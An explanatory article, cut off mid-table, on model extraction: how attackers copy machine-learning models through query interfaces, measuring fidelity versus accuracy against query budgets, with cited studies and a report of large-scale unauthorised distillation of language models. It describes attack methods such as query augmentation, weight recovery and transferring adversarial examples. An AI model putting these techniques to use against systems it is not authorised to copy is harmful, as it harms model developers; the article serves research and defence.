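# Fidelity and query budgets in model extraction: how closely a copy can match the original, and at what cost in queries

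## What is model extraction, and what does a query give the attacker?

Model extraction, which many researchers call model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model without seeing inside it. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its outputs, and uses that record to build a second model that behaves like the first. Developers worry about this because a good model costs a great deal in data, hardware and staff, and a copy can cost far less.

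A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets them by training, which means showing the model examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. The developer often keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send an input and receive an output. For example, the program might send a photograph and receive the label "cat", or send a question and receive a paragraph. An email provider's spam filter gives similar but cruder access, since anyone can send a message and find out whether it arrived. Security researchers use the term black-box access for cases like these, where outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs.

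A query is one input and the model's reply to it. The model under attack is the target model (papers also call it the victim, oracle or teacher), and the copy is the surrogate (also the substitute or student).

### From replies to a copy

Most attackers train their surrogate. This learning-based extraction works like ordinary supervised learning with one substitution: the target supplies the answers that human labellers would otherwise have to write. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, divide the work into four stages. The attacker acquires inputs, submits them to the target, trains the surrogate on the replies, and evaluates the result. If the query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker can make, is $B$, the attacker ends the second stage with a dataset of $B$ pairs, each holding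 an input $q_i$ and a reply $r_i$:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_B, r_B)\}, \qquad \text{surrogate} = \text{Train}(\mathcal{D})$$

In an early attack, described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits. MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained the classifier for them on 50,000 images. For each image they sent, the service returned the digit the classifier predicted, but it did not reveal the classifier's architecture or training algorithm.

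Papernot and colleagues began by drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each. An attacker cannot query every possible image, because a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 grey levels per pixel can take $256^{784}$ forms, a number with almost 1,900 digits. When they sent pure noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for. Choosing inputs is therefore a good part of the attacker's skill.

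They sent the 100 drawings to MetaMind, recorded the 100 labels and trained a first surrogate, which was poor. They then used the surrogate to choose new queries, aiming for inputs where the output varies most. For each image in the set, they calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the surrogate's score for the label the target had given. They shifted each pixel slightly in that direction and added the resulting image to the set. Each round doubled the set, and after six rounds it held $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ images.

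The attacker tests the surrogate last, using held-out inputs that were not part of its training, because it may have memorised the replies it trained on. On 9,850 held-out digits from MNIST, a standard public collection, the surrogate that started from trackpad drawings classified 67.00% correctly, and another that started from 150 MNIST images classified 81.20% correctly. MetaMind reported 94.97% accuracy for its own classifier. Accuracy is measured against the true digit. Fidelity, the other common measure, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target agree, whether or not they are right.

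In weight recovery, the attacker treats the replies as equations in the target's unknown parameters and solves them instead of training a copy. If this succeeds, the resulting copy can agree with the target on every possible input.

### What a reply contains

MetaMind's interface returned a label and nothing more. Other interfaces return more, and how much they return is the attacker's access level. The levels are easiest to tell apart by following a classifier through its last step. For an image and $K$ classes it computes $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax then turns them into scores that are positive and add up to 1:

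$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access to a classifier. Access to a language model through a text-only interface is a sixth.

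| Access level | Reply to the same photograph |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label and score | cat 0.665 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.665, dog 0.245 |
| All scores | cat 0.665, dog 0.245, fox 0.090 |
| Logits | cat 2, dog 1, fox 0 |
| Text (language models) | a written answer, without numbers |

Logits reveal slightly more than the full set of scores. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 would have produced the same 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and an attacker who sees only the scores cannot tell which logits produced them. Some authors ignore the difference and call both "soft labels".

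A language model also runs a softmax over the possible next tokens (fragments of text) for each token it produces. A text-only interface returns the chosen tokens without any probabilities. The attacker in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues has only this kind of access.

An attacker can learn much more from a full set of scores than from a label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of two handwritten 2s. A network may give the first a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give the second the reverse. An attacker with label access receives "2" both times. With precise scores, the attacker also learns that the first 2 looks rather like a 3 and the second rather like a 7, which gives some indication of how the target will treat other odd-looking digits.

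### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers by motive. Some commit theft, wanting a useful model without paying to develop it or paying for each prediction. Others are doing reconnaissance, studying the copy so they can attack the target later.

One simulated attack targeted an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker had only the public ImageNet images and queried the target on a tenth of them, about 130,000. A surrogate trained on the replies classified 64.5% of test images correctly among 1,000 classes. Training on ImageNet's own labels for the same images gave 62.5%. The replies therefore added only two percentage points, and the copy remained about twenty points below the target's 84.2%.

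A copy can be less accurate and still be useful for reconnaissance. Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a classifier err while a person still reads them correctly. Calculating the alterations requires access to a model's weights, so they used their surrogates and sent the altered digits to the target, MetaMind. It misread 84.24% of those made with the better surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the other, which had started from trackpad drawings and got a third of ordinary digits wrong.

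Reconnaissance also came first historically. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a filter and notes which ones it blocks. The spammer wants a version of the advertisement that gets through with as few changed words as possible, not a perfect model of the filter. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated the attack. More than half the time, it found a message within 17% of the fewest possible changes. But it needed many test messages, with a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer tried, and a worst case of almost 6.5 million.

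In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extended model extraction to commercial services. Amazon, Google, BigML and others let customers train models on the companies' servers, and some let customers charge third parties for predictions, which made the models worth stealing. The researchers trained models in their own accounts and then attacked them as outsiders would. On Amazon they copied a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and on BigML a decision tree with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested.

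The number of queries fell from hundreds of thousands to hundreds partly because these models were small, while Lowd and Meek's filters had almost 290,000 features. Much of the remaining difference comes from the level of access. A spammer learns only whether each message was blocked, but the services returned scores to many decimal places, which let the researchers solve for the weights. When they repeated their attacks with labels only, some needed up to 100 times as many queries.

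The same work shows why a copy is useful for preparing a further attack, even if the attacker could go on querying the target. Earlier researchers had used roughly 800,000 queries to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition model's training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a copy, then ran the reconstruction on it offline.

Work since then has concentrated on image classifiers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, collected 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, and 47 of them attack image classifiers. They judged research on other kinds of model still too scattered to support general conclusions.

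### Distillation, with and without permission

Training one model on another's outputs is also a standard technique among developers, who call it distillation. Hinton and colleagues, then at Google, wanted to compress a large network into one cheap enough to serve to many users. They softened the large network's scores by dividing every logit by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, then trained the small network to match those scores. On the MNIST test set, the large network made 67 errors. The small network made 146 when trained in the usual way and 74 when trained to match the large one's scores at a temperature of 20.

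Distillation follows the same steps as extraction, and attackers borrow from it freely. The attacker in the ImageNet example trained with a distillation temperature of 1.5. But a developer distilling its own model has the logits and usually the original training data, and can run the large network on as many inputs as it likes. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attackers can use only some distillation methods, those in which the student learns only from the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is finished.

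Extraction differs from authorised distillation in that it is done without permission. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as copying a model's functions through its query interface without authorisation. Public argument tends to blur this distinction because companies now call both practices "distillation". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three rival laboratories drew over 16 million exchanges from the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms. The same announcement describes distillation as a "widely used and legitimate training method" that leading laboratories apply to their own models. The count and the attribution are Anthropic's, based on its own records.

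### Why attackers count queries

An attacker can collect more data, rent more hardware or train for longer without the provider noticing, but every query passes through the provider's servers. Oliynyk and colleagues report that the number of queries is a common measure of an attack's efficiency. The practical reasons, according to Jagielski and Papernot's *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), are that each label the attacker needs takes another query, which may cost money and may make detection more likely.

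Model extraction has often cost very little. In 2016 Google's minimum price was 50 cents per 1,000 predictions, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 queries on average to copy a two-class logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. At that price the attack costs about two cents. The number of queries needed to copy such a model depends on the number of input features, not the amount of training data, so training it on ten times as much data would not have made it harder to copy. Anyone who intends to query the model more times than copying requires saves money by copying it first. Even the 130,000 queries of the ImageNet theft would have cost 65 dollars at Google's 2016 rate, though services with larger models may charge more.

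Queries also take time. Amazon's service took about a tenth of a second per prediction and BigML's about half a second. At Amazon's speed, 130,000 queries sent one after another take about three and a half hours, and an attacker who can submit them in batches waits less.

Detection is probably the attacker's bigger problem, since the provider can log each query together with the account that sent it. Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that a large number of queries makes an attack easy to spot. Anthropic describes a pattern that gives an attacker away, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of a prompt that looks harmless alone, all aimed at one narrow ability.

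Attackers economise accordingly. In the MetaMind attack the set of inputs doubled every round, so $n$ starting images became $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ after $\rho$ rounds. Papernot and colleagues therefore tried a thriftier version, which doubles the set for only the first $\sigma$ rounds and afterwards adds a fixed number $\kappa$ of new images per round, for a total of

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

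Starting with 100 images, doubling the set for three rounds and then adding 400 new images in each of three more rounds takes 2,000 queries, instead of the 6,400 needed to double it in all six rounds. This reduction did not significantly degrade the surrogate's accuracy.

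## Why measure success by agreement with the original rather than by accuracy?

A claim about an attack's efficiency should give both the number of queries and the quality of the resulting copy. Researchers have measured that quality in two ways. Papernot and colleagues counted how many digits their copies of MetaMind's classifier read correctly, while Tramèr and colleagues counted how often their copies gave the same answer as the target. A copy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Which measure matters depends on what the attacker wants the copy for, so Jagielski and colleagues first separated four goals.

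### Four goals, from identical weights to correct answers

Let $f$ be the target and $\hat f$ the surrogate. Each takes an input $x$ from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all possible inputs and returns a score for every class. The label is the class with the highest score, written $\arg\max f(x)$.

The most ambitious goal is exact extraction, which means a surrogate with the target's architecture and the target's weights $\theta$:

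$$\hat\theta = \theta$$

An attacker who sees only replies cannot achieve this, because many different sets of weights produce the same replies. Take one neuron of a common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It multiplies its input by a weight $w$, adds a constant $b$ and replaces any negative result with zero. The next layer multiplies the result by another weight $a$, so the neuron contributes

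$$a \cdot \max(0,\; wx + b)$$

Networks with different weights can give the same output on every input, so no sequence of queries can show which one the provider runs. For example, a ReLU neuron that contributes $a \max(0, wx + b)$ to the output, with $w = 2$, $b = -1$ and $a = 3$, gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ for an input of 2. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten and dividing $a$ by ten gives $0.3 \times 30 = 9$, and the two versions match on every other input as well. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the output either, and a layer of 100 neurons has $100!$ possible orders, a number with 158 digits. A network can also contain dead neurons, which never contribute to the output, so queries can't reveal their weights. Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a strawman for these reasons.

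Functionally equivalent extraction drops the demand for identical weights and keeps the demand for identical behaviour:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

An attacker who recovers any of the rescaled or reordered networks can run attacks that require a model's weights, and can also check whether the network's internal numbers reveal facts about an input that its task doesn't require. Nobody can confirm that the copy matches the original by trying every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking for an exact match is NP-hard even for someone who holds both sets of weights, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases.

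Fidelity extraction asks for agreement on the inputs that matter to the attacker. It needs two choices, a distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$ from which the inputs come and a similarity function $S$ that decides whether two replies match:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[\,S(\hat f(x), f(x))\,\big]$$

Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, so $S$ equals 1 when $\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)$ and 0 otherwise. An evaluator estimates the probability of a match by sending $N$ test inputs to both models and dividing the number of matches by $N$. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, describe this fraction as the surrogate's accuracy relative to the target, with the target's answers replacing the true ones. A functionally equivalent copy scores 1 for every choice of $\mathcal{D}_F$ and $S$.

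Task accuracy extraction is the easiest goal, because the surrogate does not have to match the target's mistakes. The inputs come with true labels $y$, from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$ of the task itself:

$$\text{task accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\big[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\big]$$

The target does not appear in this formula at all.

Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference between fidelity and accuracy with a target that separates red crosses from blue dots using a straight line. The line puts two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. One surrogate's line is slightly different but leaves every point on the same side as the target's does, errors included, so its fidelity on those points is perfect. Another surrogate's line classifies every point correctly, so that surrogate is more accurate but disagrees with the target on four points.

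Authors do not always distinguish accuracy from fidelity. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists "extraction accuracy" and fidelity as separate metrics but defines both by how well the copy reproduces the target's predictions. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported "accuracy" compares the copy's predictions with the true labels or with the target's predictions.

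### How far accuracy and agreement can diverge

Suppose the target errs on a share $e_1$ of inputs and the surrogate on a share $e_2$. Wherever both are right they give the same answer, so they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. That covers at most $e_1 + e_2$ of the inputs, and it covers that much only if their errors never overlap. In the other direction, if one model errs more often than the other, there must be inputs that it gets wrong and the other gets right, and these make up at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ of the total. As long as $e_1 + e_2 \le 1$, agreement therefore lies in the range

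$$1 - e_1 - e_2 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |e_1 - e_2|$$

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of image classifiers with those of people, gives the same limits on how often two observers are both right or both wrong.

Two models that are each 90% accurate can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs. On 1,000 inputs, each makes 100 mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every input, but if their mistakes fall on different inputs, they disagree on 200.

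The range of possible agreement is twice as wide as the smaller of the two error rates, so accuracy alone sometimes shows which copy is more faithful. MetaMind's classifier was wrong on about 5% of digits, and the copy that began from trackpad drawings was wrong on 33%. If MetaMind's rate held for the same test digits, the two agreed on between 62% and 72% of them. The other copy, wrong on 18.8%, agreed with the target on between 76% and 86%. These ranges don't overlap, so the more accurate copy was also the more faithful one, whichever digits each model got wrong. Accuracy is less informative once copies come close to the target, as they do in the better attacks.

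When the target is right, matching it and being right are the same thing. Fidelity and accuracy can therefore differ only on inputs where the target is wrong, and the gap between them never exceeds the target's error rate. Jagielski and colleagues report both measures for twelve surrogates of two small image classifiers, whose accuracies were 97.36% and 95.75%. Fidelity was higher than accuracy in every case, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points. One surrogate scored 93.29% for accuracy and 93.99% for fidelity. On the 4.25% of test images that its target misclassified, it repeated the target's mistake more often than it found the right answer, by a margin of 0.7% of all test images. Someone who experiments only with targets this accurate could easily conclude that the two measures are interchangeable. Their ImageNet target was wrong on 15.8% of inputs when it had to name the single correct class,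 which leaves room for a gap of up to 15.8 points.

Accurate models also agree a good deal without any copying. Two unrelated two-class models, each 90% accurate and with independent errors, are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines a measure that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, from the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and rescales the rest:

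$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

With 91% observed agreement, the two models would score $(0.91 - 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This corrected score is undefined when both models are perfect, because its formula divides by zero, and it cannot be high when their accuracies differ a lot. The usual fidelity formulas in extraction research do not correct for chance.

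### What a faithful copy is good for

Attacks that use adversarial examples, like the altered digits that Papernot and colleagues made using their copies and sent to MetaMind, most clearly depend on fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues define transferability as the share of altered inputs that change the target's answer as well as the surrogate's. If two models have the same boundaries between classes, the same small changes to an input will fool both.

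Jagielski and colleagues tested this with copies of small networks. They had computed most of the copies' weights directly and used some training to repair numerical errors. The copies agreed with their targets on 99.31% to 100% of ordinary test digits. The researchers then altered images in 20 small steps, changing no pixel by more than 0.1 in total for digits or 0.03 for colour photographs. At every network size they tried, all the altered images that fooled a copy also fooled its target.

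So a near-exact copy is enough, but it is less clear whether an attacker needs one. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence. The researchers made several copies of a classifier of small colour photographs, using 2,000 queries for each, and first trained each surrogate on unlabelled images in a different way. The methods included autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and rebuild it, and contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo, which learn to recognise altered versions of the same image as belonging together. The researchers then made adversarial examples by shifting every pixel once by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

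| Training before any query | Fidelity after 2,000 queries | Target wrong, $\varepsilon = 0.06$ | Target wrong, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 41.27% | 58.61% | 88.71% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.02% | 50.81% | 86.49% |
| SimCLR | 70.19% | 82.70% | 89.66% |
| MoCo | 76.40% | 82.64% | 89.35% |

When the alterations are small, the more faithful copies are much better at fooling the target. With larger alterations, a copy that agrees with the target on only 41% of images does almost as well as one that agrees on 76%. Zhao and colleagues count every altered image that the target misclassifies, including any it would have misclassified unaltered, which slightly raises every copy's success rate. Fidelity seems to matter most to an attacker who has to keep the alterations small, for instance to stop a person from noticing them.

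Membership inference needs a copy that matches the target's confidence as well as its labels. The attacker wants to find out whether a particular record, perhaps a patient's, was in the target's training data, and one common clue is that models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Suppose the target gives 0.99 to its answer for a patient it trained on and 0.80 for one it did not, while the surrogate gives 0.90 for both. The labels agree, so fidelity measured by label is perfect, but the surrogate's confidence doesn't distinguish the two patients. Jagielski and colleagues say that this attack benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence.

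### The case for accuracy, and the reply

A thief who wants a working image classifier has no use for the target's mistakes and would rather have a decision boundary that classifies every point correctly, as Jagielski and Papernot acknowledge. A surrogate can even score lower on fidelity because it improves on the target. If it corrected every error of a target that is right 84.2% of the time, it would have perfect accuracy but a fidelity of only 84.2%. The developer's commercial loss would be just as great, since customers who can get equally good answers elsewhere do not care whether the errors match.

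This is a good argument for reporting accuracy, and where the worry is a cheaper rival product, accuracy is probably the more useful of the two. It is a weaker argument for dropping fidelity. The gap between the measures cannot exceed the target's error rate $e_1$, so a limit on fidelity is also a limit on accuracy:

$$\text{task accuracy} \le \text{fidelity} + e_1$$

If a target model errs on 5% of inputs and its provider could keep every copy's fidelity below 80%, every copy's accuracy on the same kind of input would stay below 85%. The same bound holds with fidelity and accuracy swapped, so either measure would serve for ordinary inputs and a good target.

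An evaluator can compute fidelity from unlabelled inputs, because the target supplies the reference. Fidelity is also defined for inputs that have no true answer, such as random pixels, while accuracy is not. An attacker looking for weaknesses may care about those inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend computing both measures even for copies built only to generate adversarial examples, since such a copy might also turn out to be good by the other standards. The two measures can also rank attacks on language models differently. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the attack whose outputs most resembled the target's did not have the highest accuracy.

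An objection also comes from the opposite side, that high fidelity does not amount to possessing the product. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, point out that a finite set of replies never singles out one surrogate. Many surrogates fit the replies about equally well and differ elsewhere. To measure how much they differ, the researchers copied classifiers that predict facts about people from census data, such as whether someone earns over $50,000. They then produced 5,000 variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its neurons, and repeated this for ten different shares from 1% to 10%. For a set $H$ of variants, a reference model $h_0$ and $n$ people, they computed

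$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in H} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the highest disagreement rate of any single variant. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one variant gives a different answer. Under one of the two attacks tested, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three prediction tasks. Yet switching off at most 3% of the neurons produced ambiguity of 20% to 74% for predicting income and 40% to 100% for predicting whether a person had moved house.

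The ambiguity figures can make individual copies seem less faithful than they are. With 5,000 variants, a person counts as ambiguous if even one variant disagrees with the reference. If each variant disagreed on a random 0.1% of people, 99% of people would be ambiguous, although every variant was 99.9% faithful. An attacker deploys only one copy, so discrepancy is the better guide. It was close to zero for moving house, around 4% to 5% for employment and 8% to 10% for income. The income figure is large enough to matter, especially if the disagreements fall mostly on one group of people. Baltz and colleagues found that measures of fairness between racial groups also varied among the variants. An overall percentage of agreement doesn't show how disagreements are spread across groups or how fairness varies.

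### Which inputs, and what counts as a match

Fidelity is always measured on some distribution of inputs, and changing that distribution can change the figure dramatically. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree, which classifies applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the tree has a special branch for those over 95. If nobody in the test set is that old, a copy that lacks the branch but otherwise matches the tree scores 100%. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) raise this problem in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions. They point to work on trees in which the researchers also tested agreement on inputs sampled uniformly from the whole input space. Oksuz and colleagues prefer that test for anyone who claims to have recovered a model's full function.

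Uniform sampling is a harsh test for image models because nearly all possible images are noise. Jagielski and colleagues retrained copies of a clothing classifier that agreed on about 93% of test photographs but only 59% to 66% of random images. The right test depends on how the copy will be used. A thief who plans to serve ordinary customers needs agreement on ordinary photographs, while an attacker preparing adversarial examples needs it on slightly altered ones.

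Fidelity also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If a content filter labels 95% of the test images as safe, a surrogate that labels every image as safe has a fidelity of 95%, even though it has learned nothing about how the filter tells images apart. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that an uneven mix of classes in the attacker's own data can also make the copy much worse than the target on some classes.

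Then there is the similarity function. In the example of the cat, dog and fox scores, the target returned 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A surrogate that returns 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 also answers "cat", so the labels match. One way of comparing the scores themselves is to add up the absolute differences, halve the sum and subtract it from 1:

$$S(p, q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

This gives 0.735 for the two replies. Close scores don't guarantee matching labels either. If the target gives cat 0.51 and dog 0.49, and the surrogate gives cat 0.49 and dog 0.51, their top labels differ even though their scores agree to 0.98.

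Some papers measure fidelity by something other than the share of inputs on which the two models agree. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which tests extraction with a budget of 500 queries, reports $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate's outputs account for. An $R^2$ of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a label agreement of 90%.

### How large a test

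An evaluator who measures fidelity on a sample gets an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) applies to rates of agreement, limits how far the estimate is likely to stray. For $N$ independent test inputs, the chance that the measured rate misses the true one by $m$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2Nm^2}$$

Zhao and colleagues copied Clarifai's commercial service for deciding whether an image is safe to view at work, and measured fidelity on 2,000 images. Setting the expression to 5% with $N = 2{,}000$ gives $m = 0.030$. Their best copy after 1,080 queries agreed with the service on 91.50% of the images, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 88.5% and 94.5%. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the margin for rates near 100%, and the usual normal approximation gives about 1.2 points. Even so, the test is too small to rank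 methods that are close together. After 720 queries, two of their other copies scored 51.95% and 53.60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under Hoeffding's inequality, guaranteeing a margin of one point takes about 18,400 test inputs, and a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million.

A perfect score is subject to the same limits. Some of the small networks that Jagielski and colleagues recovered agreed with their targets on all 10,000 test digits. If the true rate of disagreement were 0.03%, all 10,000 would still match about 5% of the time, so the test cannot rule out a rate that high. They support their claim of near-equivalence mainly by comparing the recovered weights with the original ones, which a real attacker cannot do.

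Measuring agreement also takes queries, because it requires the target's reply to every test input. Checking the copy of Clarifai's filter took 2,000 replies, nearly twice the 1,080 used to build it. Published query counts normally cover only the building. An attacker with few queries to spare may get only a rough estimate of how closely the copy matches the target. Training adds uncertainty beyond sampling error, because repeating the same training can produce a somewhat different copy.

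### What the attacker had before the first query

Fidelity has to be compared with what guessing would achieve, which depends on the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues reached a fidelity of 50.25% on Clarifai's two-class filter after 1,080 queries on randomly chosen images, without any special training beforehand. Guessing would give about 50%, so this score shows no learning. The same method reached only 22.35% after 1,500 queries to a service that recognises 17 kinds of flower, but that is almost four times the 5.9% that guessing would give, so the copy had learned something.

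Guessing is the weakest thing an attacker can do without queries. Most have some data, and many can label it themselves or find labels that other people have published. The zero-query baseline is the fidelity the attacker reaches with all of these resources and no replies from the target. Oksuz and colleagues make the equivalent demand for explanations: to measure how much an explanation leaks, compare the attacker with the same attacker deprived of the explanation, and hold everything else fixed. Applied to queries, this means that for an attacker with data and knowledge $K$, whose fidelity after $q$ queries is $F_K(q)$, the queries have contributed

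$$F_K(q) - F_K(0)$$

The ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how small that difference can be. The target was the classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs, and the surrogates were ResNets, a standard design for image classifiers, with 50 or 200 layers. The researchers trained one set of surrogates on ImageNet's about 1.3 million photographs and their public labels, which required no queries. They trained another set on the same photographs with the target's replies as labels. They scored both sets by top-5 fidelity, a lenient measure of agreement that considers a model's five highest-scoring classes instead of only the highest.

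| Surrogate | Share of ImageNet photographs | Public labels, no queries | Target's replies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 82.95% | 84.18% | 1.23 |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 84.96% | 86.36% | 1.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.93% | 94.64% | 0.71 |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 95.11% | 96.24% | 1.13 |

Taken alone, the 94.64% agreement overstates how much the attack stole, because someone who had never contacted the target could reach 93.93%. About 1.3 million queries added 0.71 points, removing about 12% of the remaining disagreements. Using a larger surrogate helped more than querying the target. The ResNet-200 that made no queries agreed with the target more often than the ResNet-50 that made 1.3 million. More data also helped more than the queries did, as going from a tenth of the photographs to all of them added about 10 points or more in every column.

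The comparison is fair because each pair of surrogates shares an architecture and a set of photographs and differs only in the labels. But ImageNet gives an attacker about as strong a start as they could hope for, with a million human labels for exactly the classes the target was tested on. Where no public labels exist, the baseline is lower and the target's replies can contribute more than they did here.

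Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that the attacker's access to data like the target's training data affects extraction more than other factors, including how queries are chosen. They conclude that current evaluations misjudge how well attacks perform. They also doubt the common assumption that extraction saves the attacker the expense of both collecting and labelling data, because attacks often rely on the attacker already having the right kind of data. A fidelity score reported without a baseline may therefore mostly reflect the data the attacker already had.

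### Fidelity within a budget

Zhao and colleagues join fidelity and the number of queries in one criterion. Given a target, a budget of $q$ queries, a goal $t$ and a validation set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$, an attack achieves $(t, q)$-extraction if it produces a surrogate within $q$ queries such that

$$\text{fidelity}(\hat f, f;\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}) \ge t$$

Their copy of Clarifai's filter agreed with the original on 89.85% of test images after 720 queries and 91.50% after 1,080, so the attack is a $(0.9, 1080)$-extraction but not a $(0.9, 720)$-extraction. They report 95.1% agreement with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16.

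A model can satisfy the criterion without querying the target. The ResNet-50 trained on public labels achieves $(0.93, 0)$-extraction of the billion-image target by top-5 agreement. It would be odd to call that an attack, so an extraction claim is informative only if $t$ exceeds the zero-query baseline. The definition also omits the attacker's data and access level, both of which affect how many queries are necessary, and it fixes label agreement as the similarity function.

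It also doesn't account for luck. An earlier definition in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) requires an attacker with at most $q$ queries to produce a good approximation of the target with a probability of at least $\gamma$. One lucky training run is therefore not enough for a method to count as successful.

Each pair $(t, q)$ is one point on a fidelity curve, which plots fidelity against the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, along with the number of queries each attack needs to reach a fixed fidelity, because a final score may not show whether a method saves ten queries or millions. They also warn that a service that explains its predictions may run the model many times to answer one request, so researchers should state whether $q$ counts requests or runs of the model.

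An experiment that reaches $t$ within $q$ queries proves that $q$ queries are enough for one attacker with one method and one dataset. To set a limit, a provider needs to know that no attacker with a given amount of data could reach $t$ within $q$ queries, and no number of failed attacks proves this.

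## How does a trained copy's fidelity grow with queries, and where does it stop?

Experiments with particular attacks can show how quickly those attacks improve with more queries, but they cannot set a limit on fidelity. Fidelity usually rises quickly at first and slowly later. The level it reaches depends at least as much on the attacker's data and training method as on the number of queries.

### Two curves from 2020

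Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), two public collections of small colour images with ten classes each. The targets classified 95.75% of CIFAR-10 test images and 97.36% of SVHN test images correctly. The attacker had the images each target was trained on (50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 73,257 for SVHN), but not their labels, and could send some of them to the target. In plain training, the surrogate learned only from the images the attacker had sent. With a method called MixMatch, it also learned from the images the attacker had not sent.

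| Target and training method | Fidelity, 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | Points per 100 queries, 250 to 1,000 | Points per 100 queries, 1,000 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% | 2.71 | 0.45 |
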